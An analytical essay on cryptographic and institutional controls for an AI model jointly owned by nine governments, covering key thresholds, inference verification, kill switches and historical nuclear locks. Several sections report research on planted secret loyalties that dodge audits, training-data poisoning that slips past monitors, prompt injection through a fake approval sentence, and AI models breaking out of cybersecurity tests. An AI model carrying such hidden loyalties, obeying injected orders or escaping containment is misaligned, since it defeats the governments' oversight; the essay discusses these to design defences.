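A theft from Drift, a cryptocurrency trading platform, shows the danger of approvals that last too long. Any two of its security council's five members could hand over control of the platform, and the change took effect at once. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) explains that the attackers misled two members into signing transactions in advance. Such signatures normally expire after roughly 90 seconds, according to Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit*, but these used a feature meant for offline signing that keeps them valid indefinitely. On 27 March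 2026 the council changed its membership, which happened to void the signatures the attackers had collected. The attackers had new ones by 30 March and used them on 1 April to take about $285 million, most of it in 31 withdrawals over 12 minutes.

BlockSec recommends that approvals expire or be revocable, and that major changes take effect only after a compulsory delay. The founders need an expiry date on each signature as well as on the deployment. Otherwise the host could collect six signatures over two years and present them together, even though the governments that signed had since changed their minds. A delay of a few days would not harm a translation service and would give a deceived government time to notice.

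### Checking which model is running

Software firms have signed their programs for decades, and the AI industry has adapted the method. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, describes a model as a collection of files that includes the weights, the settings and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the fragments that the model reads. Somebody could alter the model's behaviour by changing only the tokenizer, so the producer hashes every file, puts the hashes in one list and signs the list. Very large files can be hashed in pieces in parallel. A hash of the list then identifies the whole model, and the founders can include that hash in their permission.

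Whoever loads the model recalculates the hashes and rejects it if any differ. The Coalition for Secure AI advises doing this immediately before the files go from disk into memory, since an insider could swap them after an earlier check. Every altered version needs a new signature, including a quantized one, whose weights are rounded to fewer digits so that it runs faster. The signature proves where a model came from and that nobody has changed it, but not that it behaves well.

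The approved program would make this comparison in a sealed enclave, and the governments could identify the program from the chip's attestation. But somebody who has broken the enclave can forge the attestation, so the governments would also want evidence from the model's answers. Researchers call this inference verification, which *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) defines as confirming that a specific model, running correctly, produced a given text.

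The usual method is replay. An inspector takes a recorded prompt and answer, runs the approved model on them, and compares the internal numbers or the choice of each word with the record. The numbers never match exactly in ordinary use, because chips round differently depending on how many requests they handle at once. The inspector therefore needs to know how large a difference rounding alone can cause.

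In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) measured how much fine-tuning changes a model's output. They compared the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token and added up the differences. Honest reruns of the same model differed by at most 10.9. After fine-tuning for a single step on a single example, the difference was at least 471 for a model with 1 billion weights and at least 1,090 for one with 3 billion. An inspector using a cut-off of 15 to 20 would catch even that small change.

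*DiFR* (2025) reports that replaying 300 tokens of output is enough to tell a model from a copy whose weights have been rounded to 4 bits. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) exactly reproduces the rounding in the host's calculations. This requires the weights in the precise form the host uses and, on standard software, a record of how many requests ran together. Because the inspectors replay a random sample, they would need only tens to hundreds of ordinary processors running continuously, however many answers the data centre produces.

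Sampling works well against a host that swaps models wholesale. If 1% of the answers came from a different model and the inspectors replayed 1,000 answers at random, they would have about a one in 23,000 chance of missing every false answer. But if only one answer in a million were false, the same 1,000 replays would find a false answer about 0.1% of the time. A government that wanted a plan for one operation might need only a few hundred answers out of billions, too few for sampling to catch reliably.

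Replay also requires somebody to hold the real weights, which joint control is meant to prevent. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) offers a partial solution, in which the operator records the values that pass between blocks of layers, along with their hashes. The checker picks a block, loads it into an enclave and recalculates it, so the checking enclave holds only part of the model at a time. The same method covers fine-tuning, where the founders could recompute selected parts of the run to see whether the host had followed the approved recipe. Zero-knowledge proofs would be cleaner, since they can show that a calculation was correct without revealing the weights, but Pal and colleagues put them at thousands of times slower than running the model.

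A replay can also mislead an inspector who compares only internal values, because the host could write a text by hand, run the model over it afterwards and submit the matching values. The founders can make this much harder by fixing in advance the random numbers that the model uses to choose its words, so that an inspector can check whether the model would have chosen those words.

Replays cannot cover a conversation that the host left out of the records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a cluster, without relying on a chip that both sides trust. The recordings would supply the raw evidence for replays, but would not determine which uses are allowed or reveal a second, undeclared cluster.

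### Too many instructions to sign

A translation service for nine governments might receive a million requests a week. If the ministers signed one every second, day and night, a week's requests would take them more than eleven days. So the governments can sign only a tiny fraction of the instructions and have to delegate the rest.

States already do this with their officials. A constitution changes rarely and only with broad agreement, a law or mandate authorizes an agency to do a type of work, and a few acts, such as launching a nuclear weapon, need a specific order from a specific person. The founders could sort their instructions in a similar way:

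| Layer | Example | How the founders approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Governing document | The model may not attack a member state or favour one government | A supermajority, rarely |
| Standing mandate | A week of translation for the ministries | The normal threshold, with regular renewal |
| Grave command | Break into one named server | A separate signature for each act |

Under a standing mandate, a Japanese official would log in and ask for a translation without anyone signing anything. Releasing the weights and starting to train a successor model would be obvious candidates for individual signatures.

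Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* suggests similar measures for national governments: multi-party authorization for autonomous weapons, limits on how much autonomous force one person can command, and comprehensive logs of government AI use. These would be part of domestic law, where a legislature or court can investigate abuses, but the founders have no such body above them.

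I expect the scheme's hardest problem to be deciding what counts as routine, if only because someone could split a serious act into steps that each count as routine.

A government could assemble much of a plan to attack a partner's power grid from a thousand requests for summaries of equipment manuals, repair schedules and old incident reports. Those requests might go unnoticed, whereas a single request for the whole plan would stand out. Misuse would be even harder to detect under a mandate for defensive security work, because a list of weaknesses in a network is as useful for attacking it as for defending it.

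The founders could cap how much each member may use the model, and could let all nine read the logs. Sharing the logs would expose each ministry's confidential documents to eight foreign governments. As a compromise, the system could encrypt the logs under a split key, so that an agreed number of founders could together decrypt a particular week's logs if they suspected misuse.

### A gateway outside the model

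The founders have two ways to enforce these layers. They can put a separate program, called a gateway, in front of the model to check signatures and block anything unsigned. Or they can train the model to obey only signed orders.

A gateway is ordinary software that checks for a valid signature, and a few engineers from each government could read all of its code. It can't interpret what a request means, so it is best placed between the model and its tools. The model could then write anything about a server, but the gateway would hold any connection to one until it received a signed command naming that server.

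Trained obedience is much weaker, because a language model receives its standing instructions, the user's request and any documents as one long sequence of tokens. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to give some parts priority, but clever wording can overcome this training. If a document awaiting translation contained the sentence "the nine governments have approved the following order", the model might act on it. Security engineers call this prompt injection. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that language models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data, and that the problem may never go away completely.

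The model could use a separate program to verify signatures, but it would receive the result as more text, which an attacker could try to imitate.

Fine-tuning can also erase the habit. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of governing AI models while they run, and concludes that fine-tuning removes the controls inside a model, while controls on the surrounding platform can persist. Commercial technology already exists for 15 of the 20, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, which is the founders' problem. The host could switch off a gateway on an ordinary American server, so the gateway would have to be part of the approved program inside the sealed hardware, and the weights would never decrypt without it.

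Training still matters when the model only answers questions, because the gateway then has no tool to block, and an official could carry a written attack plan out of the building. Only the model's own refusals, or a filter that reads its answers, could stop that. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) asks what a system should do in a constitutional crisis, when different authorities disagree about what is legal. Founders who rely on training would have to answer that question for nine legal systems.

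### Loyalties planted in training

All of these checks could work as designed and still miss a secret loyalty, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines as an undisclosed, deliberately instilled tendency to advance a particular actor's interests. A joint model with a secret loyalty to one member would let that member command it without any signatures. An official could send an ordinary translation request containing some agreed detail, and the model would respond to it as an order. The hash would match because the founders had approved that very file, and the request would pass the gateway because it was valid and made under a valid mandate.

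Forethought's coup report considers leaders of AI projects the people most likely to attempt a coup. It argues that once one generation of AI systems inside a project is loyal to somebody, that person could order it to make the next generation loyal too. In 2025 this was mostly a forecast, but *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) reports that researchers can already train openly available models to have secret loyalties that evade audits based on questioning the model.

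In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave three models of up to 32 billion weights a secret loyalty to one politician. The models favoured the politician under narrow conditions and otherwise behaved normally. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it. Auditors who didn't know which politician the model favoured failed to detect the loyalty, both by hand and with an automated auditing tool. Once they knew the politician's name, the best manual technique exposed the loyalty in 17% of attempts.

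The founders' position is slightly better than those numbers suggest, because the auditors could start with a list of nine suspects. But the list might be wrong, since a loyalty could serve a president, a company or an intelligence agency. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* is more optimistic, estimating that today's audits could probably catch a secret loyalty. That may be true of a broad loyalty that affects many answers, but for a narrow one the experiment is better evidence than this estimate.

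Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data. An AI monitor that read samples of it picked out the planted examples even when they were a small share of the total, although it made more mistakes as the share fell. Two later studies make this defence look less secure:

- Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, instructed a Claude model to write training data that would pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production and still make a small research model misaligned. Given enough attempts against the monitor, it succeeded.
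- Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that planted examples with little effect alone can create a hidden trigger once clean examples join them. In a harmless demonstration, a model trained on 5,000 planted examples never answered in German. With 100,000 clean examples added, it answered in German to 72% of prompts containing one particular name, and never to the others.

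The founders should therefore keep the details of their screening from whoever supplies the data, so that a supplier can't learn to evade it. They also have to review Japan's and Canada's examples together before approving the training run, because two datasets that look safe separately may be dangerous in combination. The training permission has to cover the whole combined dataset, and the founders should judge safety by testing the finished model.

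Even that covers only the training the founders can see. If the project started from an existing American model, the other eight would inherit whatever its makers had put into it, and they could not learn about it from records of later fine-tuning.

AI companies already use a modest form of joint approval against insiders. OpenAI said in 2024 that access to the storage holding its model weights was time-limited and required approval from more than one person. Anthropic listed two-party authorization for access to model weights among its controls when it tightened its security in May 2025. Such rules stop a bribed or careless engineer from acting alone, but the approvers all work for the same chief executive. Forethought recommends security that holds up even against senior executives, which a company can hardly provide by requiring approval from two of its own employees. The founders could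 adopt the companies' practice on the project's first day, provided the two approvers worked for different governments and the rule also covered the training data and code.

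## Choosing the threshold, and what happens when governments disagree

Requiring two approvers from different governments would stop a bribed engineer but not a plot between two allies, so the founders would want more signatures for anything serious. But each extra signature makes it easier for a few governments to block something the rest want. Under a k-of-n rule, any n − k + 1 holders can block an act by withholding approval, because only k − 1 others remain. Under a six-of-nine rule, for example, it takes four founders to block an act.

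Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of the flexHEG reports, say that a state needs n − k votes to block new rules alone, where n is the total number of votes and k is the number needed to pass a rule. This is one vote too few. If a body has 100 votes and a new rule needs 67, a state with 33 votes cannot block it, because the other 67 are enough to pass it. The state needs 34.

Shamir noted in 1979 that giving every member a veto can paralyse a group. He proposed choosing the number of shares, n, and the number needed to act, k, so that a large enough majority can act and a large enough minority can block. Setting n = 2k − 1, which means five-of-nine for nine holders, balances the risks of loss and theft. The group can lose any four shares and still recover the secret, and a thief who steals any four learns nothing about it. A six-of-nine rule tolerates five stolen shares but only three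 lost ones. That seems a sensible choice for a model that could do great harm in the wrong hands, provided the holders look after their shares.

### Six founders without the United States

Forethought's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI" would let two-thirds of the founders, or six of nine, decrypt the weights. Of the 84 possible groups of six, 28 exclude the United States and could decrypt the model over its objections. These groups would also have somewhere to run it, since half of the project's computing power would be on other founders' territory.

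The treaty's voting rules lead to the opposite result. Deploying the model or releasing its weights would need two-thirds of the votes, and the United States would have 52%, so nothing major could pass without American consent. Japan and five other founders could therefore cryptographically authorize a deployment that the treaty forbids.

How many allies the United States needs depends on how the project counts votes. If all equity carried votes, the nine founders together would have 67%, a third of a percentage point above the two-thirds requirement, so one dissenting founder could defeat the other eight unless later members made up the difference. But equity that companies buy carries no votes. If the 10% reserved for countries in good standing carried votes and companies bought the remaining 23%, the United States would have 52 of 77 voting points, or 67.5%, and could meet the two-thirds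 requirement alone. The only other restraint would be the condition that two-thirds of the founders agree, which the draft treaty omits.

American negotiators would presumably notice before signing that 28 groups could meet the threshold without the United States. A government that provides more than half the money is unlikely to accept that.

### Shares inside shares

The founders can repair the lock by splitting the key twice. They first split it into two numbers that add up to the key. They then give one number to the United States and use Shamir's method to split the other among the remaining eight founders, so that any five of them can recover it.

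Suppose the key is again 7 modulo 11 and the two pieces are 5 and 2. The United States holds the 5. Suppose also that there are only three other founders and any two of them can recover the 2. The line 2 + 4x hides the 2, and its values at x = 1, 2 and 3 give Canada 6, Japan 10 and Germany 14, which is 3 modulo 11. Canada and Japan multiply their shares by the weights 2 and −1 and get 12 − 10 = 2. Adding the American 5 gives 7, the key. Without the United States, the other founders can learn only the 2, which leaves every possible key equally likely.

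In the full version, the 28 groups without the United States can no longer open the lock, but the other 56 still can. The United States can block alone, and any four of the other eight can block by acting together.

Shamir's paper offers a simpler route to the same access structure. In its example, a company's president holds three shares, each vice-president two and each executive one, and signing a cheque takes three shares. The founders could issue twelve shares, four to the United States and one to each of the others, and set the threshold at nine. The United States and any five others would then have exactly nine shares, while the other eight together would be one short. Blocking a decision would take 12 − 9 + 1 = 4 shares, which is the number the United States holds. Threshold signatures would also work with these shares, because each is an ordinary point on the curve.

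A lock could also enforce the treaty's double condition. The founders would again split the key into two pieces, then share the first among the holders in proportion to their votes, with a threshold of 67 out of 100, and the second among the founders, with a threshold of six out of nine. Opening the lock would require meeting both thresholds. But votes follow equity, so the holders would have to reshare the first piece after every sale. Until they did, the lock would enforce the previous year's distribution of votes.

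The original Intelsat used a "United States plus some others" rule. According to Forethought's history, the interim agreements of 1964 gave the United States 60.1% of the votes and guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen types of important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia had exactly 8.5% between them, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it on their own. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

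A threshold that falls with time would be useful to the founders too, but Shamir shares cannot provide it, because a key that needs six shares on the first day still needs six on day 61. A chip that checks signatures could accept six at any time, or five on a request that has been public for 60 days, as long as it has a clock that the host cannot adjust. For the decryption key, the founders would need a trusted machine that held a spare share and released it on day 60, and that machine would become a tenth key holder.

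### Absent signers and lost keys

The rules above assume that every founder can sign whenever it wants to, but ministers travel, networks fail and smart cards break. For illustration, the table assumes that each founder, independently of the others, is unreachable 5% of the time and has a 2% chance per year of deciding to stop the model.

| Signatures needed | Shares the founders can lose | Founders needed to block | Chance that enough founders are reachable | Yearly chance that enough founders decide to block |
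|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 4 | 5 | 99.997% | Under 0.001% |
| 6 of 9 | 3 | 4 | 99.9% | 0.002% |
| 7 of 9 | 2 | 3 | 99.2% | 0.06% |
| 8 of 9 | 1 | 2 | 92.9% | 1.3% |
| 9 of 9 | 0 | 1 | 63% | 17% |

Accidents alone are therefore a good reason to require fewer than nine signatures, but not fewer than six. The last column is too optimistic for the lower thresholds because disagreements between governments are not independent. A trade dispute between the United States and Europe could lead Germany and the Netherlands to oppose a renewal in the same week, and Britain might follow.

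An American veto also makes the system less reliable. Under the nested rule, enough founders are reachable only about 95% of the time, and nearly all the failures happen because the United States cannot be reached. If it insisted on a veto, it should maintain several signing sites and a duty officer for its partners.

Cryptographers have themselves made the mistake of requiring every key holder to take part. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, their professional body, could not read the result of its own election. IACR (2025) explained that three trustees each held part of the key that would decrypt the tally, and that all three had to take part so that no two could collude to fix the outcome or read individual votes. One trustee then irretrievably lost a private key, so the tally could not be decrypted even though the other two had already uploaded their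 parts.

The association cancelled the election and started another with the same candidates. It replaced the trustee, who had resigned, and announced a two-of-three rule and a written procedure for trustees. As heise online's *WTF* observed, the cryptographers had evidently worried much more about collusion than about locking themselves out. If each trustee had a 1% chance of losing a key, the old rule would fail in about 3% of elections and the new one in about 0.03%. But any two trustees can now read the votes.

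The association's members lost a month and had to vote again. If the founders lost the key to the only copies of their weights, they would lose a model that may have cost billions to train. They could catch most losses early by asking every founder to help decrypt a harmless test file a few times a year. If a share is missing, the others should reissue it promptly, because each lost share reduces by one the number of founders needed to block a decision. After three losses, a six-of-nine rule becomes a six-of-six rule, which gives every remaining founder a veto that nobody agreed to.

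The two ways of giving the United States a veto differ in what happens when a piece is lost. If the key is the sum of an American piece and a shared piece, losing the American piece makes the key unusable, as a lost piece did for the cryptographers. To guard against this, the United States would have to split its piece again, perhaps among three agencies under a two-of-three rule. With twelve equal shares, the United States could lose one of its four and still use the key with six partners instead of five, and the holders of any nine shares could replace the missing one. The founders should prefer the twelve shares for that reason.

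### Stopping the model

A wrongful start can release a file that nobody can recall, while a wrongful stop may only delay some translations, which is a reason to require many governments to start the model and few to stop it. Forethought's plan gives every founder access to kill switches but does not specify how many must agree before one works. If any single founder could use a switch, the odds in the table imply that at least one would do so in 17% of years, and the chance of it happening at least once in ten years would be 84%. If two founders had to act in the same year, the yearly chance would fall to 1.3%.

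A host can cut off a stop command, so a reliable kill switch has to work through permissions that expire. If any one founder should be able to stop the model, the chips need fresh signatures from all nine founders, and each renewal attempt has a 63% chance of success. If two founders together should be able to stop it, the chips need eight signatures. A kill switch that the host cannot evade therefore requires a high renewal threshold, which makes renewal unreliable.

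Longer renewal periods reduce the problem. If a permission lasts a week and the founders can sign the next one on any of the seven days, a short breakdown in Ottawa does no harm, but a founder that wants to stop the model may have to wait a week. To allow a faster stop, the treaty could let any one founder order a pause of 48 hours, perhaps twice a year, and oblige the host to obey. If the host ignored the order, the other governments would know within hours that something was wrong, and any four of them could let the permission lapse, which the host could not ignore.

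Destroying the model needs separate rules. Each founder might reasonably destroy chips that it owns, as Forethought's milder fallback allows. But a blocking coalition can also destroy the model by accident or in anger. If four founders under a six-of-nine rule deleted their shares, the remaining five could not decrypt the model, and weights that existed only in encrypted form would be lost for good. A lower decryption threshold would reduce this risk but make the model easier to steal. A backup key in a vault would also help, with its own five-of-nine rule and shares held by different officials.

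### Rules that expire

The founders will eventually also want to change the rules that their chips enforce. Aarne and Petrie discuss this problem in the most detail, for a larger agreement in which flexHEG chips around the world enforce common rules. Such a chip might refuse to train a model above a certain size unless the model passes safety checks. A small group of major states or blocs, called "approvers", sign changes to the rules. The manufacturer puts their public keys into the guarantee processor when it assembles the device.

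In the basic arrangement, every approver must sign a rule change, and each version of the rules expires after a set time, such as three months. If the approvers cannot agree on a new version, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one.

Unanimity protects each approver from the rest, but it also lets any one of them block a rule that all the others want. If one bloc thinks a new training method is safe, the others can't add a rule against it, so the system ends up as risk-tolerant as its most risk-tolerant member. Adding approvers makes this worse and slows every decision. Aarne and Petrie would therefore keep the group small and let smaller states share one approver's seat.

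The alternative is to pass changes by majority or supermajority vote. A large coalition could then target a state that lacks the votes to block it. The coalition could pass a rule that slowed a type of chip or model used mainly in that country, or threaten to do so until a leading AI developer shared its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to bargain for a veto. They also see a case for letting a supermajority overrule one state, as a check on concentrated power, and think states might accept this if none of them knew who would be outvoted.

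Expiry dates make sure everybody adopts new rules. If updates were voluntary, a state could delay installing a stricter version until its rivals had done so, and would then be the only one still able to do what the new version forbids. But a chip with expired rules locks itself, so if approval must be unanimous, any approver could threaten to shut down every AI chip in the agreement by refusing to sign. The most dangerous approver would be one that had secretly found a way to unlock its own chips, because it could refuse to sign and keep using them after everyone else's had locked.

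Extensions greatly weaken that threat. If any one approver can extend the old rules, the chips shut down only if every approver refuses. But after all the approvers sign a stricter version in response to a new danger, one of them could secretly extend the old version for its own data centres. Chips running the old version could not detect that a newer one exists.

A higher threshold for extensions makes a secret extension harder. Everyone who signs one has also signed the new rules, so if an extension needs five of nine approvers, five governments would have to cheat together. With only three approvers, a majority is two, so two governments could cheat together or refuse every extension until the third met their demands.

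Aarne and Petrie suggest two further defences against double signing. Chips could report which version they are running, though a government might claim that some of its chips had disappeared in transit and run them in a secret data centre. Alternatively, each approver's signing key could be kept inside a sealed guarantee processor that numbers every signature and will not sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details of this second defence to future research. It looks promising because it addresses double signing directly, but the approvers would have to trust the tamper protection on a device held by a rival.

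A fallback ruleset would also make expiry less harmful. A chip whose rules had expired would still allow a limited set of uses, such as any computation on a small cluster or running models that the approvers had already judged safe. An approver that refused to sign could still halt frontier research but could no longer shut down the chips that hospitals use. Aarne and Petrie compare the fallback to a bill of rights, and think it would make k-of-n voting more acceptable to states without a veto. They also acknowledge that early versions of flexHEG could probably not support it, and that major states would still reject an indefinite ban on their frontier research.

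A fallback is riskier for a jointly owned model than for the world's chips in general, because the host state could do whatever the fallback allowed, indefinitely and without a signature from anyone. Translating documents might be tolerable, but the fallback should not let the host's officials give the model new standing instructions.

The founders could also restrict future rules in advance. Nobody knows how to write a rule like "no future version may disadvantage a particular state" in a form that a chip could check. A ratchet, under which rules can only become looser, is much simpler. Aarne and Petrie point out that it needs almost no enforcement mechanism, because users who are free to decline updates will accept only those that give them more options. Nobody could then threaten a state with new restrictions, but the governments also could not tighten the rules in response to new dangers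 or force anyone to install a repair.

They imagine a ratchet being useful after a serious AI accident. The first chips might forbid all large computations, and the approvers would add exceptions as they learned what was safe. The strictest approver would then have the most power, since it could refuse every exception. Algorithmic progress would also make computations below the original limit more dangerous, and the approvers could not use a ratchet to lower the limit.

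Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting the vetoes. AI development could affect everyone and possibly determine whether humanity survives, so requiring every major stakeholder's consent may be justified. The argument is strongest if research and everyday use run on different chips, because the approvers' rules and vetoes would then cover only the research chips. The other chips would follow a fallback ruleset that permits normal services but prevents research.

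This argument is persuasive for training a successor model, where a veto preserves the status quo. It is much less persuasive for a model that governments already depend on, because a veto over renewal can cause sudden harm, and a government could use it to win concessions on fishing or tariffs. Separate permissions for separate uses would limit this leverage, because a dispute over military planning would not stop the translation service. Elsewhere in the same report, Aarne and Petrie describe an operating license that needs a signature from only one of several major states. By the blocking formula, all of those states would have to refuse before anyone's chips stopped. That suits chips running a hospital, but with a joint model it would let the host sign its own license.

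### When there is no time for six signatures

Suppose someone attacks the Dutch power grid at three in the morning and the joint model could help repair it. The two friendly organisations in the 2024 enclave trial needed 28 minutes for a small test, and six governments would probably need longer to agree on an order that might affect a foreign network.

The founders could sign a narrow permission in advance. It might let the model repair systems in the victim's own territory for 72 hours, once the victim and two other founders confirmed the emergency. After that, the usual six signatures would be required again. The permission would expire after a few months unless the founders signed a new one, because the thieves who robbed Drift used old approvals that never expired.

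Any emergency rule lowers the real threshold. If three of the nine founders can declare an emergency, three approvals are enough for everything the emergency permission allows, and a government that wants to misuse the model will choose that route. Limiting the permission to the victim's own systems is therefore more important than arguing over the definition of an emergency. The host state should not be able to declare an emergency alone or with only one partner.

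Security flaws are harder to handle than other emergencies. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first flexHEG versions might last only a month, so that engineers could repair bugs quickly. But a repair is also an update, so if updates need unanimous approval, an approver that was exploiting the flaw could veto it. Lowering the threshold for repairs would not help much, because a chip cannot distinguish a genuine repair from a rule change labelled as one. It would be safer to let a minority, say three founders, suspend the affected chips until everyone agreed on the repair. That minority could abuse the power, but only by suspending chips unnecessarily.

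### Changing the list of key holders

Whoever can change the list of key holders can eventually authorize any other action. Under a simple six-of-nine rule, any six founders can change the list by resharing the key without the other three, even if the treaty forbids it. If the founders used a threshold signature, the chips could not detect this, because resharing leaves the public key unchanged.

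A chip that stores nine separate public keys avoids this. Changing the list of keys would take a signed order, and the chip could require more signatures for that than for authorizing a week of translation. Eight of nine is the highest threshold that still lets the others expel a member, since nine of nine would let a member veto its own expulsion. Two close allies could still block each other's expulsion under an eight-of-nine rule, but that may be acceptable.

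Forethought's draft treaty does not say how to expel a founder. Its list of major decisions, which require two-thirds of the votes, covers refusing an applicant, amending the treaty and enforcing its agreements. The eight other founders could therefore never lawfully expel the United States, which would be very unlikely to accept a cryptographic lock that let them do so. Their remedy against a rogue host would have to be refusing to sign, which only four of them would need to do.

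Admitting new members can also take away a minority's power to block. If three members joined a group of nine and the threshold stayed at six, blocking would take seven members instead of four. Raising the threshold to eight of twelve would keep the two-thirds rule, but blocking would still take five. An order that admits a member should therefore also state the new threshold, so that existing members know before they vote whether they would be giving up a veto.

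A founder might also lose control of its key, through a coup or an occupation. The others would want to suspend that key within hours, long before they could agree on expulsion, so suspension needs a lower threshold, perhaps five. Running the model should still require six signatures while a member is suspended. If that number fell with every suspension, five founders could suspend the other four and then run the model on their own.

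## What one government can still do alone

A government that loses a vote can still try to do what it wanted without the other founders. It could send police into the data centre, give a company secret orders, keep a copy of the weights or train a model of its own. These options differ mainly in how long they take and how soon the others would notice. The times below are rough estimates.

| Way out | What the government gets | Time needed | When the partners notice |
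|---|---|---|---|
| Seizing the site | The machines and the encrypted weights, but not necessarily readable ones | Hours | At once |
| Compelling a company by law | Power to cut others off, or a chip maker's help in opening an enclave | Hours to weeks | When somebody discloses the order |
| Copying the weights during an approved run | A readable model | Minutes, after weeks of preparation | Possibly never |
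| Training a replacement | A model that needs nobody's permission | Months | Probably during construction or training |
| Using chips outside the scheme | Somewhere to run a stolen or home-made model | Days for one copy, years for a large fleet | Possibly never for one copy |

### Raids, copies and replacements

If American police seized the data centre in Virginia without warning, they might get only the hardware. If the founders ran the model under MPC, the police would find only random-looking shares. If it ran in enclaves, readable weights would stay in protected memory until the permission expired, perhaps for a week. The police would find it very hard to attach the cheap equipment that broke Intel and AMD enclaves in 2025 to a running machine, and switching the machine off would destroy the temporary key. The other founders would then refuse to release their shares again.

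A host that quietly installed the equipment before a launch that six founders had approved would not need a raid. Aarne and Petrie point out that taking a model out of the protected system may require compromising only one device, whereas secretly training a forbidden model would require compromising many. They suggest that chips log each time somebody switches them off, and that inspectors ask the owner to explain the gaps. This would help, since the host's best opportunity is while a chip is off. But once the host has the readable weights, it can send a one-terabyte file over a 10-gigabit connection in about 13 minutes, while the model in Virginia keeps running as before.

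The host then needs chips that work without authorization. Aarne and Petrie propose registering existing AI chips, inspecting data centres at random and refitting some older chips with the new locks. They expect good coverage because a fairly small number of multinational companies own most of the chips. But they concede that it would be hard to prove that no secret government data centre exists, since a government might get companies on its territory to falsify their records.

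They would also probably exempt gaming cards, reasoning that somebody with a few of these cards is unlikely to get hold of a powerful model's weights if the locks protect legitimate developers. That reasoning doesn't cover a founder that has just stolen the weights. A trillion weights at one byte each would fit on 32 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each, which could run the model slowly but usably. Tracking chips can limit how much a defector uses the model, but it can't prevent the defector from running it.

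A government could train a replacement model without breaking the cryptographic controls, though this would be slower. MacAskill's draft treaty makes the project the owner of its models, but its engineers would still know how they had built them when they returned home. A founding government could also use the joint model to train its own through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes this method, in which users send a model a massive number of questions and train another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, of doing this. Under a standing mandate for translation, the founders might detect distillation by counting requests, although a large ministry could also send many requests for legitimate translations.

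Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to look for secret projects of this kind. An agency could notice that a rival's AI researchers had abruptly changed their habits, spot an unexplained building on satellite images, or investigate companies that look like fronts. These methods are good for finding a new data centre but less useful against the United States, where the government could rent or requisition ordinary, well-known commercial data centres.

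AI models, as well as governments, might get past the cryptographic controls. In 2026, Anthropic and the independent evaluator METR both reported that AI models had broken out of cybersecurity tests into real outside systems.

### Locks on weapons in other countries

Nuclear weapons are the longest-running case of governments sharing control of dangerous machines. By the early 1960s the United States had placed many of them in allied countries, where allied crews would fly the aircraft or fire the missiles. American troops, sometimes very few, kept custody of the warheads. President Kennedy halted further shipments until there were plans for locks. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, one danger American officials wanted the locks to prevent was "an Ally Seizing a Weapon".

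In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, those of American forces included. These were early permissive action links, or PALs. An attached memo by Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out four things that a lock might do, each technically harder than the last:

- Stop one deranged person from setting off a weapon.
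- Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
- Prevent American or allied forces from using a weapon without authority during a crisis or in combat.
- Make a weapon useless to an organized group or a foreign power that had seized it by force.

Wiesner thought the recommended equipment would probably be decisive against a deranged individual and would deter unauthorized use by troops. He told Kennedy that the fourth aim, protection against seizure by a foreign power, "cannot be fully achieved" until engineers had developed weapons that would destroy themselves when someone tried to bypass the lock. The eight smaller founders would want this protection from an AI lock.

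The lock was an electromechanical switch that needed a preset number before the weapon would work. Some bombs could not be fitted with the switch, so technicians would put a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug and keep the plugs in safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner estimated that the whole program would cost about $23 million and finish in August 1964. Commanders could keep the number at any level of command, and in an emergency they could give it to the American officer beside the weapon, after which the lock would add nothing to that officer's own control.

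A lock's security also depends on whoever sets the code. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said the Air Force for years set the unlock code at its missile silos to eight zeros. The Air Force has denied this.

Officials described later, better PALs in similarly modest terms. The US Defense Department wrote in *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) that PALs "delay deliberate unauthorized human acts" and listed them beside other measures, including sensors that detect tampering and a command that disables the warhead. The Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* describes modern PALs as difficult but not impossible to bypass.

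The other measures matter as much as the lock. Under the 1996 manual, American commanders send orders to the troops guarding a weapon, and NATO commanders send separate orders to the allied unit that would deliver it. The guards hand over the weapon only when a valid order has arrived through both channels. An allied government that tried to take the weapon would first have to get past the armed American guards. The lock would then delay its use of the weapon, giving Washington time to send more troops.

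American officials sometimes worried that they would need that time. The National Security Archive recounts a claim that General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander, twice almost ordered the removal of nuclear weapons because of political instability, though Norstad later denied it. In 1975 Turkey began closing American bases after Congress cut off military aid over the invasion of Cyprus. American officials were relying on Turkish restraint as well as on their locks, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said at a White House meeting that the Turks had been behaving "responsibly".

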